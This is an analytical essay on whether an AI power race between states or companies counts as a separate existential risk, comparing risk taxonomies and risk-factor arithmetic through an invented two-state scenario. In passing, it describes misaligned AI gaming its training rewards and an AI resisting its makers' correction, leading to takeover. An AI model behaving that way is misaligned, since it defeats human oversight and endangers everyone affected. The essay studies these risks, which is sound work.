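# Should an AI-Driven Power Race Count as a Separate Existential Risk?

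## What does it mean to call an AI power race an existential risk?

An AI power race is a competition in which states or companies hurry to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect the leader to gain power over the rest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Many researchers who study extreme risks from AI think that racing makes such a loss more likely, but they disagree about whether to count the race as a separate existential risk. Some do, while others count only uncontrolled AI, war or permanent tyranny, and treat the race as a condition that makes them more likely.

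"AI power race" is not a standard term. Most authors write "AI race", "race dynamics" or "AI arms race", which also cover commercial rivalry and competition in AI weapons. The narrower term refers to a race driven by the hope of gaining dominance or the fear that a rival will gain it, which is the motive that matters most for existential risk.

No one appears to have argued at length about whether an AI power race should count separately from the disasters it might cause. Vold and Harris (2021) come closest in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* They examine three reasons for thinking AI could pose an existential risk: the difficulty of controlling very capable systems, the disruption that an AI arms race might bring, and the use of AI as a weapon. They ask whether each could lead to an existential catastrophe, but not what the race adds to a list of risks that already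 includes uncontrolled AI and nuclear war.

### Existential catastrophe and existential risk

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares definitions of such a catastrophe. The most cited is probably the philosopher Nick Bostrom's from 2013, which includes both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in his book *The Precipice* (2020) to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which still covers extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post by the research group Convergence Analysis, reports that Ord does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo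 sapiens*.

Extinction alone would make a cleaner definition, but it misses outcomes that seem about as bad. Greaves mentions a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent. "Potential" has troubles too. If it means the value of the best future still possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow has destroyed nothing, because the best future remains possible. Greaves concludes that a sound definition has to weigh futures by their probability. In the version she leans towards, an event C is an existential catastrophe when

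E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of the future and E is its probability-weighted average. The probabilities p are based on the evidence available now. Adjusting them for what C would bring about gives p_C, and adjusting them for the immediate and painless extinction of humanity gives p_X. The fraction α has to be large. Greaves suggests 90% and would also accept 50%.

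Suppose, for illustration, that the start of a race raises the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all future value from 10% to 20%. Expected value then drops from 90% to 80% of what a safe future would be worth, a loss of about 11%. With α at 50%, the start of the race would itself be an existential catastrophe only if it pushed the chance above 55%. So people who call the race an existential risk are usually making a weaker claim, that racing raises the chance of a later catastrophe. The exception would be a race that never ends and gradually reduces human control.

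### What the racers expect to win

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost all of these tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Participants in a power race compete for what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

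Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the most careful definition of the race itself. An actor races to AGI if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there faster than others. Such an actor avoids any rule that might slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. They also argue that a race needs a finishing line. There is no "GDP race" because no level of national income would decide the winner, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would. Losing is also much less frightening without a finishing line, because the loser can catch up.

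A power race differs from ordinary commerce in its stakes. A company that releases a chatbot early to win customers risks some market share if it comes second. The same company is in a power race if it hurries because it expects whoever comes first to be able to dominate everyone else. In practice, the two motives mix. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has opposed certain rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying that they would hurt the United States in an AGI race with China. An outsider can hardly tell from such a statement how much OpenAI is motivated by geopolitics and how much by the cost of licences.

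Military competition over narrow AI, meaning AI that works only in specific domains, need not be a power race. Two states can compete over drone guidance for years, each seeking a battlefield advantage, without either expecting to rule the other permanently. Rendall and colleagues criticize scholars of international relations for concentrating overwhelmingly on narrow AI and neglecting general AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, however, that any AI powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage could be the object of a race, even if it is not general. Whether a competition is a power race therefore depends more on the expected prize than on the type of system.

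Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain dominance, because it might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. But believing that the winner will dominate can produce the same haste even if the belief is wrong. Influential people do believe it, including President Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Both papers doubt whether governments yet act in line with this rhetoric.

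Two further terms describe what could go wrong. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers intended. This can happen because developers train systems with rewards that only roughly match what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Lock-in occurs when a political order or set of values becomes fixed for so long that it is effectively permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made impossible to remove, though its subjects do not know this and still reasonably hope to overthrow it. In her example, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, no matter when the subjects find out.

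### Two states and four endings

Suppose two states, Norland and Velia, each have nuclear weapons and several leading AI companies. Each government believes that the first state to develop superintelligence will gain lasting dominance, and each fears the other's rule more than an accident in its own laboratories.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small table of payoffs to reconstruct the reasoning that would move such governments. If both states hold back, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 2. Norland does better by racing whatever Velia does, and vice versa, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Only the order of the numbers matters. They think the dangers of a race should lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, which makes the outcome worse but still leaves each state better off racing, whatever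 the other does. They also reject the idea that a state must take its rival's choice as given.

The race between Norland and Velia could end in at least four ways.

- **An AI nobody controls.** Norland's leading company, a month ahead, skips the tests that would have delayed it by two. The new system turns out to have goals its makers never intended, and it is capable enough to stop them from correcting it.
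- **A war.** Velia's government learns that Norland is close to superintelligence and strikes its data centres. Norland answers, and the exchange becomes nuclear.
- **One side's permanent rule.** Norland's system does what its leaders ask. They use it to disarm Velia, then to make their own removal impossible, at home as well as abroad.
- **Endless competition.** Neither state pulls clear. Each hands more of its military, economic and political decisions to AI systems, because the side that waits for human judgement falls behind. After some decades no person or institution in either country can change course, although every system is still doing what its operators asked.

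A reader of the existing literature could classify all four without mentioning a race, as misaligned AI, great-power war, permanent tyranny and the gradual loss of human influence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list of catastrophic risks from AI has an entry for each: takeover by misaligned AGI, preventive war, the misuse of aligned AGI for world domination, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that behave as intended. Their fifth entry is a breakdown in which rapid AI progress causes one disruption after another until social systems collapse permanently. The list does not include the race, which they treat as something that makes the listed risks worse.

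These headings can overlap, because "misaligned AI" can be defined very broadly. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, whether by one AI system or many, as the key danger. Some versions of the endless competition would fit that description, but not those in which the systems are aligned with their operators and competition between the operators removes human control.

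The war may also fall short of an existential catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an outcome catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, which is far less than the loss of humanity's future. Vold and Harris note that experts consider human extinction from nuclear war relatively unlikely, and that the after-effects would be more likely to cause it than the explosions. A war between Norland and Velia would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered from it.

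### Three senses of counting separately

Counting the race separately can mean including it as a separate term in a sum of probabilities, giving it its own category in a taxonomy, or treating it as a distinct problem to work on.

Adding up the risks is the strictest test. Suppose an analyst gives the following chances of existential catastrophe in the world of Norland and Velia, counting each possible catastrophe under only one heading. The figures are invented.

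| Heading | Chance | Part that would vanish without the race |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 4 points |
| Great-power war | 2% | 1 point |
| Permanent tyranny | 3% | 2 points |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 3% | 2 points |
| Total | 18% | 9 points |

The race accounts for half of the danger. Yet if the analyst adds a fifth line, "AI power race, 9%", the total rises to 27% although the world is no more dangerous. This is double counting, because it counts the same probability of catastrophe under two headings. She could avoid it by moving the 9 points out of the other lines, but "misaligned AI" would then fall to 6%, and anyone who used that figure to judge how much misalignment matters would badly underestimate it. The race adds to the total only if it can cause a catastrophe that none of the four headings covers, such as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's cascading breakdown.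 If the race adds a 1% chance of that, the total becomes 19%, and the extra point is unassigned risk, meaning the part of the existential risk from the race that falls under no other category. Even that point would belong under another heading if the list had one for social collapse.

Real estimates would be harder to separate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the chances of misaligned takeover and deliberate misuse may move in opposite directions, since evidence that AI systems will obey their makers makes takeover seem less likely but also suggests that a would-be dictator could use them.

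The race can be a very important problem to work on even if it adds nothing of its own to the total risk. Tables of causes of death list lung cancer and heart disease but not smoking, and health ministries still campaign against smoking. In the invented case, a perfect technical solution to misalignment would leave the risks of war, tyranny and gradual loss of influence largely in place, whereas a treaty that ended the race would remove up to 9 points across all four risks. Whether anyone should work on the treaty also depends on other things, chiefly how likely the two governments are to sign and keep it and how many people are already working on it.

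The headings in a taxonomy of risks depend on its purpose and on the feature it sorts by. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the categories in this literature as fairly subjective, and the schemes it surveys differ. One lists "AI race" alongside malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Another lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural risks", which come from the incentives and environment AI creates. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* treats conflict that AI makes more likely or more severe as a risk factor, meaning something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe by making one or more hazards more likely or worse.

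Vold and Harris show how much these senses can differ. They give the race its own section and class it as a structural risk, but almost everything in that section would already be counted in a total that included uncontrolled AI and nuclear war. They say cutting corners on safety poses an existential risk only indirectly, by making it more likely that humans lose control of an advanced system, and they leave open whether a war between the competitors would be existential at all.

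## How are lists of existential risks built?

A list of risks becomes a taxonomy when its entries are sorted by one feature, called the principle of division. A library can shelve its books by subject or by author, but if it has one shelf for history and another for authors from A to M, Edward Gibbon's history of Rome belongs on both. Logicians traditionally hold that a division should use one principle at a time, have classes that do not overlap, and leave nothing out. The classes should also be useful for the list's purpose. A taxonomy may use a second principle within each class, as when a library shelves by subject and then by the author's surname.

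Overlaps and gaps matter most when someone adds up the risks. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a direct way to estimate humanity's chances of avoiding disaster, which is to add up the probabilities of all possible disasters and subtract the total from one. The answer is right only if the list counts every catastrophe exactly once, which is why an extra line for the race gave a wrong total in the invented figures for Norland and Velia. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of the field, argues that researchers still have no framework for categorising existential risks "consistently, comprehensively, and rigorously".

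### Outcomes and origins

Bostrom sorts catastrophes into four classes by how the future would go wrong, and hopes that a clearer picture of the threats will lead to better strategies. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity", a form of life with far greater capacities than people have now. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. Each class includes a catch-all entry, "something unforeseen".

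Within each class he switches to sorting by cause, so the same cause can appear in more than one class. A badly programmed superintelligence is among the bangs because it might annihilate humanity, and among the shrieks because it might instead take over and pursue its faulty goals. Listing it twice is not double counting as long as each probability covers only one of the two outcomes.

Races appear inside other entries. Bostrom's entry on the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology includes an arms race between states that have self-replicating machines. He reports an argument that this race would be less stable than the nuclear one, because each side would have overwhelming reasons to keep building weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. His entry on nuclear war mentions future arms races, and his entry on a repressive world regime imagines a small group that controls the first superintelligence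 and chooses its goals. Among the whimpers, he mentions a race to colonise space that uses up shared resources. He could have listed an arms race separately, since the entries at this level are causes, but it would have overlapped with the entries on nanotechnology and nuclear war.

Bostrom's 2013 version, which Cremer and Kemp summarise, arranges the classes along a timeline. Humanity may go extinct before it reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. It may also survive but never reach maturity, reach it in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it and then be ruined. These classes are less likely to overlap than the earlier ones because a civilisation either reaches maturity or does not. A race fits them no better, though, because they describe outcomes and a race is a way of arriving at one.

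The list also depends on how severe an event must be to count. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's 2002 definition sets this threshold needlessly high, and so excludes events that cause mass suffering across the planet without ending humanity. With a lower threshold, almost any nuclear war between Norland and Velia would be on the list, not only one from which humanity never recovers.

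In *The Precipice*, Ord classifies existential risks by outcome (extinction, unrecovered collapse and permanent dystopia) and by origin (natural, anthropogenic, or human-made, and future). The anthropogenic and future categories overlap unless "anthropogenic" means only human-made risks that already exist, because an AI system out of control would be both human-made and in the future. A race between states is human-made, but it is not itself a hazard like a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal, and it fits better with what Ord calls risk factors.

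### The parts of a catastrophe

Some schemes break each catastrophe into components instead of assigning it to a category. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* describes every scenario by three components: the critical system that fails, the way the threat spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or mitigate it. For example, an asteroid impact becomes a global catastrophe if nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, the dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight undermines the food supply. The scheme is meant to reveal gaps in knowledge and factors that many scenarios share.

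A race is this kind of shared factor. If Norland and Velia fight a nuclear war that darkens the sky, the food system fails, smoke in the atmosphere spreads the damage, and the race helps explain why nobody prevented the war. The race could also help explain why nobody prevented an AI accident. The scheme fits permanent tyranny less well, because a dictatorship might leave food, water and the climate intact. It would fit only if political institutions counted as a critical system.

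Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow their division from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, or what kills us. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, or how we die. Exposure is the interface between the two. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings can collapse. The authors think that concentrating on hazards leads to narrow technical fixes, such as subsidies for AI safety research, and leaves slower, more complex routes to disaster unaddressed. A "boring apocalypse" is a slow collapse of this kind, in which no single event need be large enough to end civilisation.

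Liu and colleagues then divide vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are inherent in human existence, such as the need for food and air. Others come from a failure to act, from careless action, or from a deliberate choice. They list competitive pressure and perverse incentives that block coordination under careless action, but a lack of global coordination under failure to act. A race therefore belongs in both categories, because it involves both competition and the absence of a treaty. They admit that the line between these two categories is thin when institutions are at fault. They also list misaligned AI as a deliberate vulnerability, which is odd because nobody intended the system's goals, although its makers do build it on purpose.

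A race is hard to include in a sum of risks because it is multiplied with other factors. Suppose Norland's accident requires both a dangerous system and a developer too rushed to test it. Removing either one eliminates the whole risk. If an analyst attributes to each factor all the risk that removing it would eliminate, the two shares add up to 200%.

Another way to sort extinction risks is by the stage at which people could still stop them. To cause extinction, a disaster has to start, spread across the world and then kill the last survivors. Humanity can therefore prevent it, respond as it spreads, or be resilient enough for some people to survive. This groups risks that the same policies might reduce. A race would mainly weaken prevention, because hurried developers test less. It could also weaken the response if Norland hid an accident from Velia to protect its lead. Permanent tyranny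 doesn't fit this scheme because it need not cause extinction.

### A class built on incentives

Unlike any of these schemes, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses a strategic situation to define a class. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

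Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

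He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Type-1:** a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type-2a:** powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to use that ability.
- **Type-2b:** a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
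- **Type-0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it with ordinary care cause devastation by accident.

The main example of Type-2a is a Cold War with less fortunate technology. In the real Cold War, missile submarines helped assure each superpower that it could retaliate after an attack. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect. Whoever struck first might have survived relatively unscathed, while the other side would have been destroyed. Leaders with no wish to end civilisation could then have started a war because they feared the enemy was about to attack. A Type-2a vulnerability is dangerous because its incentives would move ordinary decision-makers, whereas a Type-1 vulnerability depends on a few people with very unusual motives.

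Another of Bostrom's examples is closer to an AI race. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because the scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the yield. Bostrom imagines a scenario, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which a bomb really could ignite the atmosphere and the scientists could easily have overlooked this.

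In one version, careful work leaves a 1% chance of ignition, and ruling it in or out would take another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler wouldn't wait, and might have gone ahead with the test. Bostrom counts the resulting disaster as Type-2a even though nobody intended it, because the strategic situation gave the scientists a reason to take the risk. He counts a disaster as Type-0 only if the actors would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination, because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the harms.

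In a footnote, he says that a race to develop machine superintelligence could be a real case of Type-2a if the leading developer had to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

Norland's accident fits this description well. Its leading company has an incentive to skip the tests, no authority can hold Velia to a pause, and the new system is, by assumption, capable enough to do the damage. The accident is Type-2a if the company would have run the tests and found the fault had the two states been able to trust each other to wait. It is Type-0 if the company would have launched even with that trust because it believed the system was safe.

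This distinction divides "misaligned AI" the same way the invented figures in the first section do. Of the 10 points assigned to misaligned AI, the 4 that would vanish without the race belong in Type-2a, and most of the other 6 belong in Type-0. So a taxonomy can list the danger from racing separately without counting it twice, but only if it splits the entry for misaligned AI.

A race with a one-in-ten chance of disaster fits the vulnerable world hypothesis less closely, because the hypothesis is about devastation that is extremely likely. But the definition of Type-2a mentions only ability and incentives, and Castle Bravissimo involves a 1% chance. Such a race could therefore be Type-2a without making the world vulnerable in the sense of the hypothesis.

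The threshold for devastation is a bigger problem. It includes a war that kills 15% of humanity, even if the survivors recover completely, but excludes a permanent dictatorship that kills few people and keeps the economy growing. Bostrom mentions another version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at existential catastrophe, which includes permanently blighting humanity's future potential. A list of existential risks would need that version to include Type-2a.

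Type-2a is also much broader than an AI race. It covers a nuclear first strike, a reckless bomb test and any other devastation that powerful actors have incentives to cause or risk. It is a good precedent for sorting dangers by the incentives behind them, with the AI race as one case among several. It gives less support for listing the race beside misaligned AI and nuclear war, which are hazards. A list with all three would sort some dangers by incentive and others by hazard, and the same accident in Norland's laboratory would appear under both the race and misaligned AI.

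The incentives matter to Bostrom because they affect the remedy. He thinks civilisation would need real-time worldwide surveillance if individuals could easily kill hundreds of millions of people. He recommends building better ways to resolve international disputes while the world is relatively peaceful, as a defence against technologies that strengthen the incentives for harmful use.

### Norland and Velia in each scheme

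The table applies the definitions in each scheme to the four possible endings of the race, and then to the race itself.

| Scheme | An AI nobody controls | War | One side's permanent rule | Endless competition | The race itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002: outcome | Bang or shriek | Bang or crunch | Shriek or crunch | Whimper | No class |
| Ord: outcome | Extinction or dystopia | Extinction or unrecovered collapse | Dystopia | Perhaps dystopia | No class |
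| *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*: system, spread, failed prevention | Depends on which systems the AI disrupts | Food supply, through smoke | Fits only if political institutions are a critical system | Same difficulty | Failed prevention |
| Liu and colleagues: hazard, vulnerability, exposure | Hazard, or deliberate vulnerability | Hazard | Hazard | Vulnerability without a clear hazard | Vulnerability |
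| Stage of defence | Failure of prevention, then response | Failure at any stage | Outside the scheme | Outside, unless humans die out | Weakens prevention |
| Bostrom, 2019: ability and incentives | Type-2a or Type-0 | Type-2a | Type-2a, if the bar is existential catastrophe | Closest to Type-2b | Type-2a |

Endless competition is the hardest ending to classify. It resembles Type-2b if many companies and agencies each hand over a few more decisions to AI systems, but Norland and Velia are only two states, and each is powerful enough to matter on its own. The ending is a whimper only if the civilisation that loses control is already posthuman, and a crunch if ordinary humans lose control and never become posthuman.

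An AI-driven power race fits into every scheme that sorts existential risks by causes, weaknesses or incentives, but into none that sorts them by outcomes. Misaligned AI is not an outcome either, and its entries in Bostrom's 2002 scheme appear only at the second level, among the causes. The list "misaligned AI, nuclear war, engineered pandemics" is sorted by hazard, so a race does not belong on it, just as smoking does not belong in a table of causes of death.

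### Values and neglected causes

Cremer and Kemp think the best-known lists reflect their authors' values. They call the dominant approach "techno-utopian" because it combines a hope for posthuman life with an ethics of maximizing total well-being and giving overwhelming weight to the far future. They point out that Bostrom's original definition would class a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would find the two equivalent.

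The choice of values could change how people judge an end to the race. Suppose Norland and Velia sign a treaty permanently banning advanced AI, and the ban keeps humanity from ever becoming posthuman. Under Bostrom's 2002 scheme, the treaty would have caused a crunch. Someone who did not care about posthuman life might consider the treaty a complete success.

Cremer and Kemp also complain that the lists concentrate on hazards and rarely examine what produces them. They say much of the literature treats dangerous technology as bound to arrive whatever people decide, or as almost certain because of military and economic competition. Anyone who assumes this will see a race as background to every entry on the list, and will not think of listing it or trying to stop it. They offer weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to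 disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 convention against the hostile use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research.

They would also stop asking "Is this an existential risk?" and instead ask how much a process or event raises the likelihood of human extinction in a given state of the world, and by what plausible pathways. That question applies to an AI power race as readily as to an AI system, and we could answer it without settling whether the race is a risk in its own right.

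The complaint about causes is only partly fair to Bostrom. His 2002 paper already called for an international security system that could prevent arms races, and his Type-2a class is almost entirely about incentives. A defender of the older lists could add that a list of causes cannot replace a list of outcomes for estimating total risk. Adding up the probabilities of the causes would not give the total, because one cause can contribute to several catastrophes and one catastrophe can have several causes.

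The complaint about values is harder to answer. Bostrom writes that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. His defenders can say that any list that goes beyond extinction has to judge which futures are bad, and Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden. They propose studying the risks of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of what kinds of society are worth having. That would make it easier to agree about the risks, but different fields would then study different outcomes of the race. Researchers could estimate the chance of a war or a lethal AI accident without settling any deep ethical question, but they would have to decide what makes a society a dystopia before they could say whether Norland's permanent rule was a catastrophe.

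## When is something a risk in its own right and when a risk factor?

An asteroid could destroy humanity by itself. A war between great powers might do so too, but it could also make other disasters more likely by wrecking the cooperation that prevents them. In *The Precipice*, Ord called this kind of influence an "existential risk factor". The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* describes the opposite, a security factor, which makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

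In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord explained that the size of a risk factor is the amount by which total existential risk would fall without it. He guessed that guaranteeing no great-power war this century would remove about a tenth of the total. He puts the total for the next hundred years at one in six, so great-power war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than the risk from asteroids, yet he thinks people who worry about existential risk tend to welcome someone working on asteroids as one of their own but not someone working on world peace.

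*The Precipice* makes the measure more exact. The contribution of a factor F to existential risk is

Pr(X | f = f_now) − Pr(X | f = f_min)

Here X is an existential catastrophe and f is the level of the factor. The present level is f_now, and f_min is the lowest level anyone could achieve, which need not be zero. If no treaty could push the chance of an AI power race below 10%, the formula would measure only how much the probability of X would fall if the chance of a race were lowered to 10%. The figure for the imaginary button is larger because the button removes the race completely.

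### The comparison with tobacco

Ord got the idea of risk factors partly from his earlier work in global health, where researchers break down illness by disease but also ask how much of it would disappear without smoking. Tables of causes of death don't list smoking, so researchers measure it separately as a risk factor.

The Global Burden of Disease is an international study of the causes of illness and death. Its 2021 edition covers 88 risk factors, according to *Global, regional, and national burden of oral cancer from 1990 to 2021*. The main measure for each is the population attributable fraction, which *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* defines as the share of disease or deaths that would disappear if exposure to the factor fell to some other level and everything else stayed the same. For tobacco, researchers often set that level at zero.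 The 2021 edition uses the exposure level with the lowest risk for the population, much as Ord uses the lowest achievable level of a factor.

These fractions can add up to more than 100% because many deaths have several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives the global study's 2017 figures for deaths from cancer of the oesophagus: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass index and 7.3% for chewing tobacco, a total of 115.8%. *The Promise of Prevention*, a study of life expectancy in the United States, uses the example of people who smoke and have high blood pressure. Reducing either one might prevent some of their deaths from cardiovascular disease, so those deaths count towards both.

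Statisticians can make the shares add up to 100%. The method in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* separates deaths due to each of the five factors alone from deaths due to combinations of them. Smoking's share then falls from 39.1% to 16.3%. Combinations account for about a third of the deaths, and other causes for about a quarter. But a health minister deciding on a tobacco tax needs to know how many of these deaths would disappear if nobody smoked, and the 16.3% figure doesn't measure that.

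A disease can also be a risk factor for another disease. *The contribution of major depression to the global burden* compares the actual amount of ischaemic heart disease with the amount expected if no one had major depression. Depression has its own entry in the statistics, and the heart disease it helps to cause still counts as heart disease.

The comparison with tobacco fails on evidence, because epidemiologists can compare millions of smokers with non-smokers, but nobody can compare civilisations that raced for superintelligence with ones that did not. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a critique of Ord's chapter, lists several difficulties, including how to estimate causal effects with little or no precedent and how to allow for correlations between factors. Ord's figure of a tenth for great-power war is a guess, and any figure for an AI power race would be too.

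### The race in invented numbers

The earlier figures for Norland and Velia were based on the race being certain. The figures below, also invented, are based on a 50% chance of a race. "War" means a war from which humanity never recovers, and at most one of the three endings can occur.

| Ending | If there is a race | If there is no race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8% | 3% | 5.5% |
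| War | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Tyranny | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Total | 13% | 5% | 9% |

The race has a 50% chance of happening, so each overall figure is the average of the figures with and without it. Preventing the race would cut the total risk from 9% to 5%, so the race contributes 4 percentage points. If the best achievable treaty still left a 10% chance of a race, the total would fall only to 5.8%, and the race's contribution by Ord's formula would be 3.2 points.

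Listing the race as a fourth line would raise the total to 13%, the same double count as before, since its 4 points are already in the table: 2.5 under loss of control, 1 under war and 0.5 under tyranny. (The risk is also 13% if a race is certain, but only because the race happens to have a probability of 50% in this example.)

Now suppose researchers could solve alignment, and that this would remove all 5.5 points of loss of control and leave the chances of war and tyranny unchanged. Unsolved alignment then contributes 5.5 points and the race contributes 4. These add up to 9.5 points, more than the total risk of 9%, because they both include the 2.5 points of loss of control that either solving alignment or ending the race would remove. Similarly, treating blood pressure or giving up smoking might save the same patient. Doing both would cut the total risk by 7 points, to 2%.

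The value of each remedy therefore depends on what else people do. Preventing the race lowers the risk by 4 points if alignment remains unsolved, but by only 1.5 if researchers have already solved it. Ord gives the same warning in his interview with 80,000 Hours, where he says that after someone has pressed one button, another "won't do what it says on the tin".

The calculation also assumes that the race causes the whole difference between the two columns. Perhaps states race only when they already distrust each other, and that distrust would cause some wars even without a race. A treaty that ended the race but left the distrust would then lower the risk by less than 4 points.

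The race is a large factor in this example because it is likely and acts on a large hazard. If it had only a 1% chance of happening and the conditional figures stayed the same, it would contribute only 0.08 points. Ord is sceptical of "double catastrophes" for a similar reason. Two independent events that each have a one in a hundred chance will coincide only once in ten thousand times. He therefore doubts that climate change adds much to existential risk by making natural pandemics worse. He thinks climate change could matter more if the strain it puts on governments raised the much larger risks from AI or engineered pandemics by, say, a tenth.

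A race could also increase dangers that have little to do with AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes an AI arms race as a general risk factor because states may spend resources on AI that they could have used to reduce existential risk. If Norland cut its pandemic defences to pay for computer chips, the race would contribute more to existential risk. But a fatal outbreak would still be classed as a pandemic risk, so this would not make the race a separate risk.

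### Great-power war as a precedent

Great-power war is the closest precedent for the race, because researchers treat it both as a possible existential catastrophe and as a cause of others. *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours, describes three ways such conflict could affect the long-term future.

International tension can do harm without any fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union also continued to develop biological weapons after signing the 1972 convention against them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Clare calls tension an existential risk factor and says it could lead countries to neglect safety to develop AI and other technologies faster.

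War could also cause an existential catastrophe directly. Clare's best guess is that the probability of this in the next century is between 0.05% and 2%. He puts the chance of some kind of great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, so he evidently expects humanity to recover from most such wars. In his third pathway, a war on the scale of the Second World War could still alter the course of the future by changing international institutions and the balance of power.

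Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), drew the pathways differently in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. His third pathway there was a war that left civilisation too weak to survive some later disaster. He put the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100 at 1% to 2%, and warned that more research could change some of the underlying probabilities by a factor of ten. He left tension out of the calculation because he was too unsure of its effects. Tension might even reduce some risks, by encouraging states to develop defensive technology or by making them adopt more varied policies, so that they do not all make the same mistake.

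War is therefore both a hazard and a risk factor. Suppose that in the invented example, a war between Norland and Velia would also lead each government to deploy untested AI systems. Preventing war would then reduce total risk by more than the 2 points listed for war, because it would also reduce the risk from loss of control. An analyst could keep war on the list for the catastrophes it causes directly and record its full contribution separately, but adding the two figures would count the direct catastrophes twice.

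Clare's estimate of 0.05% to 2% covers catastrophes that war causes directly. Ord's estimate of 1.7 percentage points includes those catastrophes and all the other risk that would disappear if there were no great-power war. The top of Clare's range is higher than Ord's figure even though Ord's covers more, which suggests how rough both estimates are.

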